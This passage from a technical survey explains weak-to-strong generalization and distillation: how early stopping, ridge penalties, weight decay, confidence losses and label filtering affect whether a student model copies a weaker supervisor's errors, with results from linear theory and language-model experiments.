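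The supervisor's best penalty is the variance of the label noise multiplied by the number of features and divided by the number of true labels. If the supervisor's penalty is at least this large, no student with an ordinary ridge penalty can beat the supervisor. If the supervisor's penalty is smaller, a student with more pseudolabels than features can beat it with any sufficiently small penalty. A student with fewer pseudolabels than features needs a penalty within a middle range, and in some cases no penalty works.

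Suppose the supervisor fits 500 features to 2,000 true labels with a noise variance of 1 and no penalty. Its squared error, not counting noise in the test labels, is about 0.33. A student trained with a penalty of *λ* on unlimited pseudolabels learns the supervisor's weights divided by 1 + *λ*. The best penalty for the student is 1/3, which multiplies every weight by 0.75 and lowers the error to 0.25. But if the supervisor had used its own best penalty, its error would have been 0.236, lower than the student's.

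In this example the student learns every component at the same rate, so it can't learn the truth before the error. It improves on the supervisor because noise made the supervisor's weights too large and the penalty shrinks them. Stopping early, at a time of about 1.4, also leaves the student's weights at 0.75 times the supervisor's. The rule of thumb would have given 3 for this time.

In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a student can also improve faster than its supervisor as data grows. A scaling law describes how error falls with more data, and its exponent measures how fast. Both models used random features, but each could have its own number of features, number of examples and ridge penalty. They found that no student has a better exponent than a supervisor with the best settings.

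A student can improve much more on a badly tuned supervisor. If most of the supervisor's error comes from fitting noise, a student with the right penalty and size always has a better exponent, meaning its error falls faster as the supervisor gets more true labels. For some settings, the supervisor's error doesn't fall at all with more true labels, while the student's falls as fast as any method's could. In one such case, where error can at best fall as the number of true labels to the power −2/3, multiplying those labels by 1,000 cuts the student's error about 100-fold and leaves the supervisor's unchanged. The student also needs more pseudolabels, but no true labels of its own.

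A student can also improve on the exponent when the supervisor mainly errs by missing part of the truth. This is possible even if the supervisor's training labels contain no noise, but the student then needs more features than the supervisor.

Pretraining can let a student outperform even a well-tuned supervisor. Moniri and Hassani modelled this by giving the student a weighted ridge penalty, weaker along a direction learned in pretraining, and the supervisor an ordinary ridge penalty at its best setting. The student never outperformed the supervisor when that direction was poorly aligned with the ground truth, but it did for a range of penalties when the two were closely aligned. Whether a given amount of regularization helps therefore depends on which patterns it suppresses.

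Moniri and Hassani's analysis of a small nonlinear network gives another reason to limit training. The task combines an easy skill, which the supervisor can teach, with a hard one, which only the student has, from pretraining. After a single step of gradient descent on the supervisor's labels, the student has learned some of the easy skill and still has the hard one. Moniri and Hassani warn that too much training on these labels can make the student forget the hard skill, in which case early stopping would help preserve it, but their theorem covers only the single step.

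### Weight decay in neural networks

In neural networks, weight decay can make longer training beneficial. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which the answer is the remainder after division by a fixed number. They replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones, which the networks could memorize while still answering new questions correctly. With weight decay, the networks first fitted all their labels and learned the arithmetic, then unlearned the wrong labels. If 30% of the labels were wrong, for instance, accuracy measured against the training labels would drop from 100% to 70%, because the network would now give the right answer where the label is wrong.

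Stopping at the first peak in training accuracy would have kept the memorized errors. But those errors were random, and memorizing them takes larger weights than learning the arithmetic rule alone. The experiment gives no reason to expect weight decay to remove a systematic error, and weight decay might even favour such an error if it is simpler than the correct rule.

There is little direct evidence on whether weight decay reduces copying in language models. Shi, Cheng and colleagues report in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that strong models overfit significantly to weak supervisors' wrong labels, but this finding is not a test of weight decay.

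Weight decay probably does little in a short fine-tuning run. A common version multiplies each parameter at every step by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the decay strength. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay strength of 0.1, decay alone shrinks the parameters by only about 1% over 10,000 steps. In such a run, the number of steps probably limits copying far more than the decay does. Much stronger decay would have an effect sooner, but it would also pull the model away from what it learned in pretraining.

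### Students that win after training converges

A student can outperform its supervisor after full training, without a regularization penalty, if it has the right number of pseudolabels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Zeinalpour and Najafi, shows this for two linear models with the same features and training rule. The supervisor learns from noisy true labels, and the student learns from pseudolabels, which are the supervisor's outputs on new inputs. When many sets of weights fit the labels exactly, the training rule selects the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is also the solution that gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero.

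If the student has at least as many pseudolabels as features, only the supervisor's weights fit them all, and the student becomes an exact copy. With fewer pseudolabels, it keeps only the part of the supervisor's weights that its inputs determine. On average, it keeps more of the weights on high-variance features than on low-variance ones. This shrinks both the correct part of the weights and the errors in them, and the student benefits if the reduction in errors outweighs the loss of the correct part.

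One set of simulations used 400 features, with the variance of the *k*-th equal to *k*<sup>−1.8</sup>, and a supervisor with 200 true labels and a noise variance of 0.5. Students did worse than the supervisor on average until they had about 17 pseudolabels, then did better, though the gain shrank toward zero as the number approached 400. When the variance fell more steeply across features (*k*<sup>−2.2</sup>) and the noise variance was 2, students did better than the supervisor with one or two pseudolabels, worse with 3 to 29, and better again with 30 or more, until the gain vanished near 400.

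Zeinalpour and Najafi also studied students with more random features than their supervisor. Here the true labels contain no noise, and the supervisor's errors come only from having too few features. Suppose the inputs have 400 dimensions, 20 of which determine the true labels, and that the supervisor has 16 features and the student 320. The formulas then predict that the student does better than the supervisor with about 45 to 143 pseudolabels, worse with between 143 and about 650, and better again with any larger number.

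In the lower range, the shortage of pseudolabels filters out the supervisor's errors, and adding more eventually lets them through. Above 650 pseudolabels, the student's limit of 320 features filters out the errors instead, and adding more pseudolabels only makes its estimates steadier. But if the student also had more than 400 features, nothing would filter out the errors and it would copy the supervisor exactly.

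Whether more pseudolabels harm the student therefore depends on what else limits it. Zeinalpour and Najafi point out that Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline with more supervisor-labelled data when distilling language models. In contrast, *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* proves that enough pseudolabels always produce a gain in its theoretical model if the unlabelled data has the same mix of groups as the supervisor's training data. If the mix differs, the student may not gain at all.

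A converged student can succeed even when its supervisor is barely better than chance. Wu and Sahai's *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) studies linear classifiers that fit every training label exactly. Benign overfitting means that a model fits even the wrong labels and still does well on new examples. As the problem grows, the supervisor's accuracy approaches that of random guessing, but its labels remain slightly correlated with the correct ones. The student's features are better suited to the task, so it can still learn to classify new examples correctly if it has enough of these labels. A weaker supervisor must provide more labels, and with too few the student also does no better than chance.

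According to Zeinalpour and Najafi, the result in *Weak-to-strong generalization is nearly inevitable (in linear models)* (Geng, Hansen and Li, May 2026) concerns logistic training for a finite time and relies on stopping before convergence. It therefore supports early stopping and doesn't show that fully trained students usually outperform their supervisors, although the title could suggest that.

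### When more data makes early stopping necessary

The same student may need early stopping with a large training set but not with a smaller one. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun trained networks on artificial images made of three patches. Two patches contain signals that indicate the correct label, some easy to learn and some hard, and the third contains only noise. The supervisor is a linear network that can't use the hard signals, so it guesses on images whose signals are all hard. The student is a nonlinear network that could in principle classify every image correctly.

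The student can learn the hard signals because some images contain both an easy signal and a hard one. The supervisor labels these images correctly using the easy signal, and the student learns from those labels what the hard signal means. The student can then use the hard signal to classify images on which the supervisor only guesses.

In the experiment, 30% of images had only hard signals, and the supervisor's accuracy was 85.1%. The researchers then trained students on three amounts of data:

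| Pseudolabels | What happened during training |
|---|---|
| 75 | The student fitted every label, and its test accuracy stayed close to the supervisor's |
| 2,000 | Test accuracy rose more slowly than training accuracy but ended above the supervisor's |
| 20,000 | Test accuracy became nearly perfect early on, then fell as training continued |

With either 75 or 2,000 examples, the student fits labels mostly by memorizing the noise patches. This is harmful with 75 examples because the student sees too few hard signals to learn them properly. It is benign with 2,000 because the student can use an image's noise to memorize its wrong label without losing what it has learned about the signals.

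With 20,000 examples, the student learns the signals faster than it can memorize the noise. Oh and colleagues proved that early stopping helps in this case. At the stopping time in their proof, the student gives the true answer even for training images that the supervisor labelled incorrectly, so it agrees with about 85% of the pseudolabels, which matches the supervisor's true accuracy. Further training pushes the student to fit the remaining 15%, which are incorrect, and in their experiments test accuracy could fall to the supervisor's level or lower. They didn't prove this later decline, but they offer an explanation based on the loss.

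With a loss like cross-entropy, an example pushes harder on the parameters when the student gives its label less probability. Suppose the student gives every true answer a probability of 0.99. Each correctly labelled example then pushes with a strength of 0.01, and each wrongly labelled one with a strength of 0.99. If 15% of the labels are wrong, they push about 17 times as hard in total as the correct ones. The correct labels have more total influence early in training, but once the student has learned them, the wrong labels dominate the updates. Many of the wrong labels are on images with only hard signals, so these updates can undo what the student learned about those signals.

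The researchers looked for the same pattern in handwritten digits. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to make them hard to see, surrounded every digit with noise, and joined the digits in pairs that were both even or both odd. The models had to say which. A small network trained on 500 true labels supervised a larger one, and each student trained for 300 epochs:

| Pseudolabels | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Difference |
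|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | +0.7 |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory predicts. The evidence is weak, though, because each size had only five runs, and student accuracy typically varied by one to four percentage points between runs. The final accuracies also don't show whether the students with 2,500 pseudolabels had been better earlier in training, which the theory predicts for abundant data.

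### Combining limits

With a ridge penalty as well as a stopping time, the linear student that starts from zero has learned

$$w_i(t) = \frac{\psi_i}{\psi_i + \lambda}\left(1 - e^{-(\psi_i + \lambda)t}\right) s_i$$

by time *t*. The penalty lowers the level at which each weight settles and makes it settle sooner. In the two-component example, a penalty of 0.05 holds the student's copy of the supervisor's 0.3 error to about 0.05. It gets almost all the way there by *t* = 80 and then hardly changes. At *t* = 500 the student's squared error is 0.0048, compared with 0.089 without the penalty. Once the penalty has taken hold, it makes almost no difference when training stops.

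The results of Wu, Chen and colleagues put data, size and ridge strength on one scale. Suppose component *k* has variance *k*<sup>−*α*</sup>, and the student has *n* pseudolabels, *p* random features and a ridge penalty *λ* added to its total loss over all examples. The number of components it can effectively fit is then of the order of

$$\min\left\{\left(\frac{n}{\lambda}\right)^{1/\alpha},\; n,\; p\right\}$$

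To get a better exponent than its supervisor, the student has to fit fewer components than the supervisor does. The number it fits is limited by the pseudolabels, the features or the penalty, whichever allows the fewest. With *α* = 2, 10,000 pseudolabels, 1,000 features and a penalty of 1, the penalty limits the student to about 100 components, and adding features wouldn't change that. If the penalty were negligible, the number of features would limit the student to about 1,000 components.

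Wu, Chen and colleagues note that their framework doesn't directly capture early stopping, but it could be added using the formula for learning speeds. By time *t*, a student has learned mainly the roughly *t*<sup>1/*α*</sup> components with speeds above 1/*t*. In the same example, stopping at *t* = 2,500 would limit the student to about 50 components, half as many as the penalty allows. Beyond about *t* = 10,000, the penalty becomes the tighter limit, and further training changes little.

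If longer training does no harm in an experiment, another limit, such as weight decay or a small dataset, may already be keeping the student from copying its supervisor's errors. The student could start copying them with weaker weight decay, more pseudolabels or a larger model, so a stopping time that works in one set-up may not work after any of those changes.

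## Language models fine-tuned on a weaker model's labels

The most detailed evidence on training length in language models comes from 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues. The experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, which were trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The models share an architecture and a pretraining dataset, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

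### Three kinds of task

The researchers tested pairs of models on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and reward modeling (predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred). The language datasets cover topics such as sentiment, ethics and common sense, and the researchers turned them all into yes-or-no questions.

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
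| Supervisor's label | A probability | Its preferred move | A probability |
| Training length | 2 epochs | 5 epochs | 1 epoch |
| Early stopping | On held-out weak labels | None | None |
| Typical PGR | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Near 0 for the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | About 0.1 |

On the language tasks, the default rule chose a stopping point using held-out labels from the supervisor, which contain its errors too.

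To see the effect of training length, we need to follow the same student through one run, because the tasks in this table's columns differ in too many other ways to compare training lengths across them.

### How accuracy changes during training

In reward modeling, the student's true accuracy usually kept rising to the end of the epoch when the student and supervisor were close in size, but often rose at first and then fell well before the end when the student was much larger. Burns and colleagues saw the same pattern on language tasks.

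They then measured how much oracle stopping, which picks the best checkpoint using the true answers, would have helped. One point of PGR here means 0.01.

| Task | Pairs and loss | Oracle stopping compared with | Gain in PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward modeling | All pairs, ordinary loss | Final checkpoint | About 5 points |
| Language tasks | All pairs, ordinary loss | Final checkpoint | 15 points |
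| Language tasks | All pairs, ordinary loss | Stopping on weak labels | 10 points |
| Language tasks | Large gaps, ordinary loss | Stopping on weak labels | 15 points |
| Language tasks | Large gaps, confidence loss | Stopping on weak labels | About 5 points |

Across all pairs on the language tasks, early stopping based on weak labels captured only about a third of the available gain. In reward modeling, the 5-point gain would raise typical PGR by half, from about 0.1 to about 0.15.

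These gains may be slightly too high. Each accuracy measurement includes some random error, and picking the best of many checkpoints tends to pick one whose accuracy was overestimated. PGR magnifies this error. If the ceiling is 10 percentage points above the supervisor, overestimating accuracy by one point adds 10 points to PGR.

Early stopping still helped when the student was better prepared for the task. In one variant of the reward-modeling experiment, the student first trained on the text of the conversations and replies, ignoring which replies people preferred. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points, and oracle stopping raised it further, to between 0.3 and 0.4.

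In chess, some students fine-tuned for five epochs on a much weaker supervisor's moves became worse at finding the best move than the same model with no fine-tuning. The models had already seen many games by strong players in pretraining.

### Whether the student is copying

On all three kinds of task, students trained with the ordinary loss agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. This is a further sign of copying, which falling accuracy alone doesn't prove.

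Burns and colleagues also tested what happens when the errors fall in different places. For each language dataset they built several sets of labels, all exactly as accurate as a real supervisor's. One set had random errors, while others had errors on the longest questions, on the shortest, on those where the ceiling model was least confident, or on those where it was most confidently correct. Tracking student-supervisor agreement on three datasets showed three patterns:

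- With a real supervisor's labels, the student often went through an early period of improving on the supervisor, then started learning its errors.
- With errors on the longest questions, the student learned the errors much sooner.
- With random errors, the student often kept improving throughout training.

The best time to stop training depends on how easily the student can predict the supervisor's errors. When these errors follow an obvious rule, the student may learn them so quickly that there is little time to stop before it does.

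A simpler experiment separated the two kinds of error more cleanly. It used linear probes, which are linear classifiers that take a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as input. The supervisor probe received only some of the activations, while the student received all of them and could therefore reproduce any rule the supervisor used. Students trained on their supervisors' labels for a set of science questions were hardly more accurate than the supervisors. When the researchers replaced those labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, students were much more accurate than the labels.

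They then combined the two by adding random errors to the labels of a probe that used 300 activations. The student recovered roughly the probe's original accuracy, which means it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every question giving the supervisor's opinion of the answer, so the student could copy the supervisor just by repeating that opinion. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

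A student that copies its supervisor's errors can still encode the correct answers. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained with true labels on the original student's activations reached 72% accuracy. After the student was fine-tuned on weak labels, a probe trained the same way reached 78%, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned on true labels. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to extract from the student's activations, even though its outputs repeated some of the flaws. However, the probe needs true labels, so it doesn't solve the problem when none are available.

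### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues tried to reduce copying by changing the loss so that a confident student could disagree with its supervisor. Their confidence loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss. For question *x*, *f*(*x*) is the student's probability that the answer is "yes", and *f<sub>w</sub>*(*x*) is the supervisor's. The last term, *f̂<sub>t</sub>*(*x*), is the student's own probability rounded to 0 or 1, and *α* sets how much weight it gets. Each training step works as follows:

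1. The student gives a probability for every question in the batch.
2. The algorithm sets the threshold *t* so that exactly half of these probabilities are above it.
3. It rounds probabilities above the threshold to 1 and the rest to 0.
4. It mixes these rounded answers with the supervisor's labels in the proportions *α* and 1 − *α*, and updates the student toward the mixture.

The value of *α* rises steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, then stays at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

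Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the supervisor gives it 0.2. At the start of training the target is 0.2, so the update pushes the student toward "no". Once *α* reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, which lowers the student's confidence slightly but doesn't change its answer. When *α* is at least 0.5, the target for any answer rounded to 1 is at least 0.5, even if the supervisor is certain the answer is "no".

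The confidence loss therefore works a little like early stopping applied to each question separately. The student learns the task from the supervisor's labels early in training, and after that the labels are much less able to reverse the student's answers. However, the loss also reinforces any errors the student has already copied.

The gains were largest where the gap between supervisor and student was widest. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.80. Smaller students did slightly worse than they did with the ordinary loss. Students agreed with the supervisor less often, mostly because they repeated fewer of its errors, and in a few settings the student matched the true labels more often than its training labels.

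The confidence loss also made the stopping time less important. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the advantage of oracle stopping over stopping on weak labels shrank from 15 points of PGR to about 5. But the method requires a rough estimate of how often each answer is correct. Here each answer was correct about half the time because the researchers had balanced their datasets, a step they consider practical only for tasks with few possible answers. The loss also helped little when the supervisor's opinion was written into the question. In that setting, PGR averaged 0.046 and varied widely between tasks.

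In preliminary tests, more general constraints on the student produced no significant improvement. The researchers tried stronger weight decay, dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training) and LoRA (which fine-tunes only a small correction to each layer). They did not tune each method fully, so the evidence is weak, but it is some of the only direct evidence on weight decay in this setting. They add that such constraints could matter more for students that are better at fitting their supervisor's labels.

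### Larger students share fewer errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with a given supervisor less than smaller students did, and the difference was especially clear on questions the supervisor got wrong. We might have expected larger students to copy more, since they can fit more complicated patterns. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited.

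Larger students agreed less with their supervisors on all three kinds of task: language, chess and reward modeling. The paper's discussion states that this happened without early stopping, but according to its training details, the language runs did stop early based on weak labels. Early stopping can't be the whole explanation, because agreement also fell with student size in chess and reward modeling, which didn't use it.

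A bigger problem is that a more capable student would share fewer errors with its supervisor even if it copied nothing. When the supervisor gets a yes-or-no question wrong, any student that also gets it wrong must give the same answer, and larger models are wrong less often. The result shows that larger students share fewer errors, but to tell how much of the difference comes from less copying, we would need to compare each student with the same model trained on true labels, as Goel and colleagues did.

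The finding can also be reconciled with the accuracy curves, in which large gaps produced the clearest declines. Suppose a small student repeats 60% of its supervisor's errors throughout training, while a large one repeats 20% at its best checkpoint and 35% at the end. The large student gets worse with extra training but still finishes with fewer shared errors than the small one.

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic a guide to future models supervised by people. Their students had no special experience of predicting what a smaller model would say, but a model trained on a huge amount of human writing may be very good at predicting what people will say, including when they are wrong. It could then learn human errors quickly, as the students did with errors on the longest questions, which would leave less time to stop training before copying begins.

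They also caution that pretraining text may already contain answers to many of their tasks. To check whether weak-to-strong generalization depends on this, they used an image classifier with 56.6% accuracy to supervise linear probes on two vision models that had never trained on image labels. The students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, for PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42, so a student can beat its supervisor without having seen such answers before.

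### Later experiments with open models

In its replication with models of 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, EleutherAI found weak-to-strong generalization on all 21 datasets that were hard enough to be informative. The published results compare methods rather than training lengths, so they provide less evidence about the effect of duration.

The confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the earlier results, since Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at roughly these model sizes. EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel its own training data and then trained a fresh copy on the new labels, hoping to limit how much of the supervisor's error the copy learned. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.

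EleutherAI suggests that duration matters because pretraining and the weak labels favor different hypotheses. Pretraining makes the truth a more natural hypothesis for the student, but the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's habits, which predict them more accurately. The student's starting assumptions count for more early in training, and with enough training the evidence from the labels can outweigh them.

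Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how the amount of pretraining affects whether a student outperforms its supervisor. They took checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two open models, 154 from Pythia 6.9B and 317 from OLMo 7B, and fine-tuned each on preference labels from a model of about one billion parameters. Roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to beat their supervisor, but later ones did, and the gains eventually leveled off.

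Yao and colleagues varied the length of pretraining but fixed fine-tuning at one epoch to limit overfitting. They trained only the final layer on the weak labels. Their curves for longer fine-tuning come from a simulation with artificial data. Students that started close to the truth quickly beat the supervisor, then slowly fell back toward its level over 2,000 steps, while a student that started far from the truth never beat it. If real models behave the same way, stopping early helps only a student that starts close enough to the truth.

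Ordinary fine-tuning can also run too long, and the effect is easy to confuse with copying the supervisor's mistakes. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models trained on 15,000 examples usually reached their lowest loss on held-out examples after about two epochs. In all 12 of its experiments with larger datasets, four epochs gave a higher loss than the better of one or two, though scores on the trained task held steady. The loss rose because examples were repeated, whereas the reward models trained by Burns and colleagues lost true accuracy before they had seen any example twice. A number of epochs that is safe for ordinary fine-tuning may therefore be too many for weak labels.

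None of these later experiments tracked a language model's true accuracy step by step as it trained on a weaker model's labels, so the evidence that accuracy rises and then falls within one run still comes mainly from the 2023 curves.

### Does filtering the labels help?

Removing enough wrong labels would leave the student fewer mistakes to copy, so how long training lasts might not matter much. Simple filters have had mixed results. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when labels were about 60% accurate but stopped being useful at around 70% to 80%. EleutherAI removed the roughly 10% of examples whose labels disagreed most with a probe of the student's activations, and got worse results than with no filtering.

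Shi and colleagues had more success with mathematics problems. Their supervisor answered each question ten times. They kept the most common answer if it came up often enough and dropped the question otherwise. After training on the kept answers, the student answered the dropped questions. The researchers filtered its answers in the same way and trained a fresh copy of the student on both sets of answers.

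| Supervisor and student | Measure on GSM8K | No filtering | Filtered | With student's answers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B → 70B | Accuracy | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% |
| | PGR | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek 7B → 67B | Accuracy | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% |
| | PGR | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems. The figures imply that Llama's ceiling was only about 5.6 percentage points above the supervisor, so a 6.3-point gain in accuracy was enough to produce the large jump in performance gap recovered (PGR).

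Filtering too strictly made the students worse. As Shi and colleagues raised the filtering threshold on a harder set of problems, label accuracy kept improving, but the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of counting and probability questions fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. This left the students with too little practice on hard questions, so the researchers brought the discarded questions back.

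Shi and colleagues describe the harm from wrong labels as overfitting, but they trained every student for two epochs. Their results show that better labels produce better students after that much training, but not whether accuracy had peaked earlier in the unfiltered runs or whether filtering would have prevented a decline.

A more accurate filter uses the supervisor's activations. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from these activations whether the supervisor's answer was right, then kept the labels with the highest scores. Training the network requires true labels, but they can come from a different dataset with the same question format. On general-knowledge questions with a Qwen3 supervisor, 98% of the selected labels were correct.

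| Task | Student | No fine-tuning | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge | Qwen3 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2 13B | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

Filtered labels worked about as well as true ones on general knowledge, even though the supervisors scored only 43.1% (OLMo2 1B) and 52.6% (Qwen3 0.6B). The results also show that PGR can overstate how much a student gains from fine-tuning. OLMo2 13B has a PGR of 0.83 with random weak labels, but its PGR was already 0.81 before any fine-tuning. Measuring progress from the student's performance before fine-tuning, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues do, is therefore more informative. By their measure, random weak labels gave this student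 12% of the improvement that true labels gave, and filtered labels gave it 96%.

The chess results are less consistent. OLMo2 remained far below its counterpart trained on true labels, while Qwen3 did better than its own counterpart. Label accuracy can't explain Qwen3's advantage, because true labels are fully accurate. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, the 14B student still scored 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from which puzzles the filter chose. The filter selected easier puzzles more often, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the gain, because a random selection with the same mix of difficulty gave only 35.9%.

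Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed when they compared filters, so their main results don't show whether filtering makes early stopping less important. There is a good theoretical reason to think it could. In the earlier example, the supervisor mislabels 60% of long questions, so a fully trained student gets every long question wrong. Out of 100 long questions, 60 have wrong labels and 40 have right ones. If a filter removes half of the wrong labels and none of the right ones, 30 wrong labels remain against 40 right ones. The right answer is now the more common label, so with enough data the student learns to get every long question right, however long it trains.

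The filter doesn't have to be very accurate to do this, but it does have to detect this particular kind of error. If it relies on confidence, and the supervisor is equally confident in its right and wrong labels for long questions, the filter will remove the same proportion of each. The split stays at 60 to 40, and the fully trained student still copies the error. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to train students on filtered and unfiltered labels and compare their true accuracy at every checkpoint.

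### The best supervisor can depend on training length

Instead of filtering one supervisor's labels, a developer could look for a supervisor whose errors the student is less likely to learn. Li and Cai's analysis covers this choice for linear students, including those that start from zero and stop at a time fixed in advance. Let *f* be the truth, *e* the supervisor's error and *T* the effect of the student's training, which may pass some patterns on in full and shrink others. The student's average squared error is then

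$$\|Te - (f - Tf)\|^2$$

Here *Te* is the part of the supervisor's error that the student has copied, and *f* − *Tf* is the part of the truth that it has not yet learned. Longer training usually increases the copied part and reduces the unlearned part. The two can partly cancel, for example when the supervisor exaggerates a pattern that the student has only half learned.

The ranking of supervisors can change with the stopping time because *T* does. In the earlier example, the truth is 1 on a fast component and 0 on a slow one. Supervisor A's only error is 0.3 on the slow component. Supervisor B's only error is 0.2 on the fast component, where it gives 0.8 instead of 1.

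| | Supervisor's own squared error | Student's error at *t* = 5 | Student's error after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 0.09 | 0.0003 | 0.09 |
| Supervisor B | 0.04 | 0.042 | 0.04 |

B is the more accurate supervisor, but a student that stops training at *t* = 5 does far better with A. B is the better choice only after about *t* = 110. A developer who picks the more accurate supervisor and stops early could therefore end up with the worse student.

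It is unknown how often accuracy is misleading in practice. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. All their experiments used artificial data, and their theory covers fine-tuning a whole language model only if the model behaves approximately like a linear one. The theory also requires the same training rule for every supervisor, so it doesn't apply if the developer picks a new stopping time for each set of labels.

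## Distillation and the length of training

Distillation trains a student on the outputs of a supervisor model, which researchers in this field call the teacher. The goal is usually a model that takes less compute to run than the teacher. If the teacher is better than anything the student could become on its own, the student should copy it faithfully, and longer training usually helps. But faithful copying limits a student that could outperform its teacher.

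### Soft targets and temperature

A teacher can give a probability for every possible answer, and these probabilities are called soft targets. For example, it might give a photograph 90% for "cat", 9% for "fox" and 1% for "truck". The single label "cat" would leave out the photograph's resemblance to a fox, and knowing about that resemblance may help a small student learn what cats look like.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the usual loss in 2015:

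$$L = -\tau^2 \sum_j p_j^{(\tau)} \log q_j^{(\tau)}$$

Here *p<sub>j</sub>* is the teacher's probability for answer *j* and *q<sub>j</sub>* is the student's. The temperature *τ* (tau) flattens both sets of probabilities before the comparison by raising each one to the power 1/*τ* and rescaling them to add up to 1. A temperature of 2 turns 90%, 9% and 1% into about 70%, 22% and 7%, and a temperature of 4 gives about 53%, 30% and 17%. Unlikely answers therefore count for more at high temperatures. The factor *τ*<sup>2</sup> keeps the updates from becoming too small.

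The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. At a temperature of 1, it exceeds that minimum by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's probability distribution is from the teacher's.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, show that whether extra training helps a student can depend on which teacher outputs it learns from. They trained students of 198 million parameters either on the teacher's full probabilities or only on its most likely next token. The teachers were well calibrated, meaning that their confidence closely matched how often they were right. Increasing training from about 4 billion tokens to at least 128 billion improved the calibration of students trained on full probabilities and worsened it for students trained on the top token. The top token alone doesn't show how uncertain the teacher was, so more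 training on it makes the student more overconfident.

### A larger student returns to its teacher's level

Busbridge and colleagues also looked for students that outperform their teachers. They trained language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, not from the token that came next in the text. The researchers measured each student's cross-entropy on held-out text, where the ground truth is what people wrote.

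One study trained student models on between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens. A student larger than its teacher had a higher loss than the teacher when trained on too few tokens, and a lower loss when trained on more. With even more training, the student's loss rose until it matched the teacher's. Students outperformed teachers of up to 2.72 billion parameters, which had been trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

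The researchers explain only the two ends of this curve. A larger student can represent the function its teacher computes, so once it has seen the teacher's outputs on enough text, it matches the teacher everywhere. They say this doesn't explain why the student outperforms the teacher in between. The student may learn the teacher's errors slowly, or Zeinalpour and Najafi's theory of limited pseudolabels may account for it. All of the models used weight decay, but the student still returned to the teacher's level.

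Training on more tokens can mean using new text or repeating old text, and the longest runs probably did both. The researchers report that their largest models repeated data when trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. For 12.6 billion parameters that is about 252 billion tokens, so a run of 512 billion tokens on the same corpus almost certainly repeated text too. They attribute the decline to the student seeing the teacher's behaviour on enough different text, so by their account avoiding repetition wouldn't prevent it. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of new text from the effect of repetition.

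Their scaling law also does not predict when the decline begins. It sets the student's loss equal to the teacher's plus a positive amount that shrinks with more data and a larger student. The formula can therefore describe a student's loss falling toward the teacher's, but not a student that overtakes its teacher and then falls back.

### Repeated passes over fixed responses

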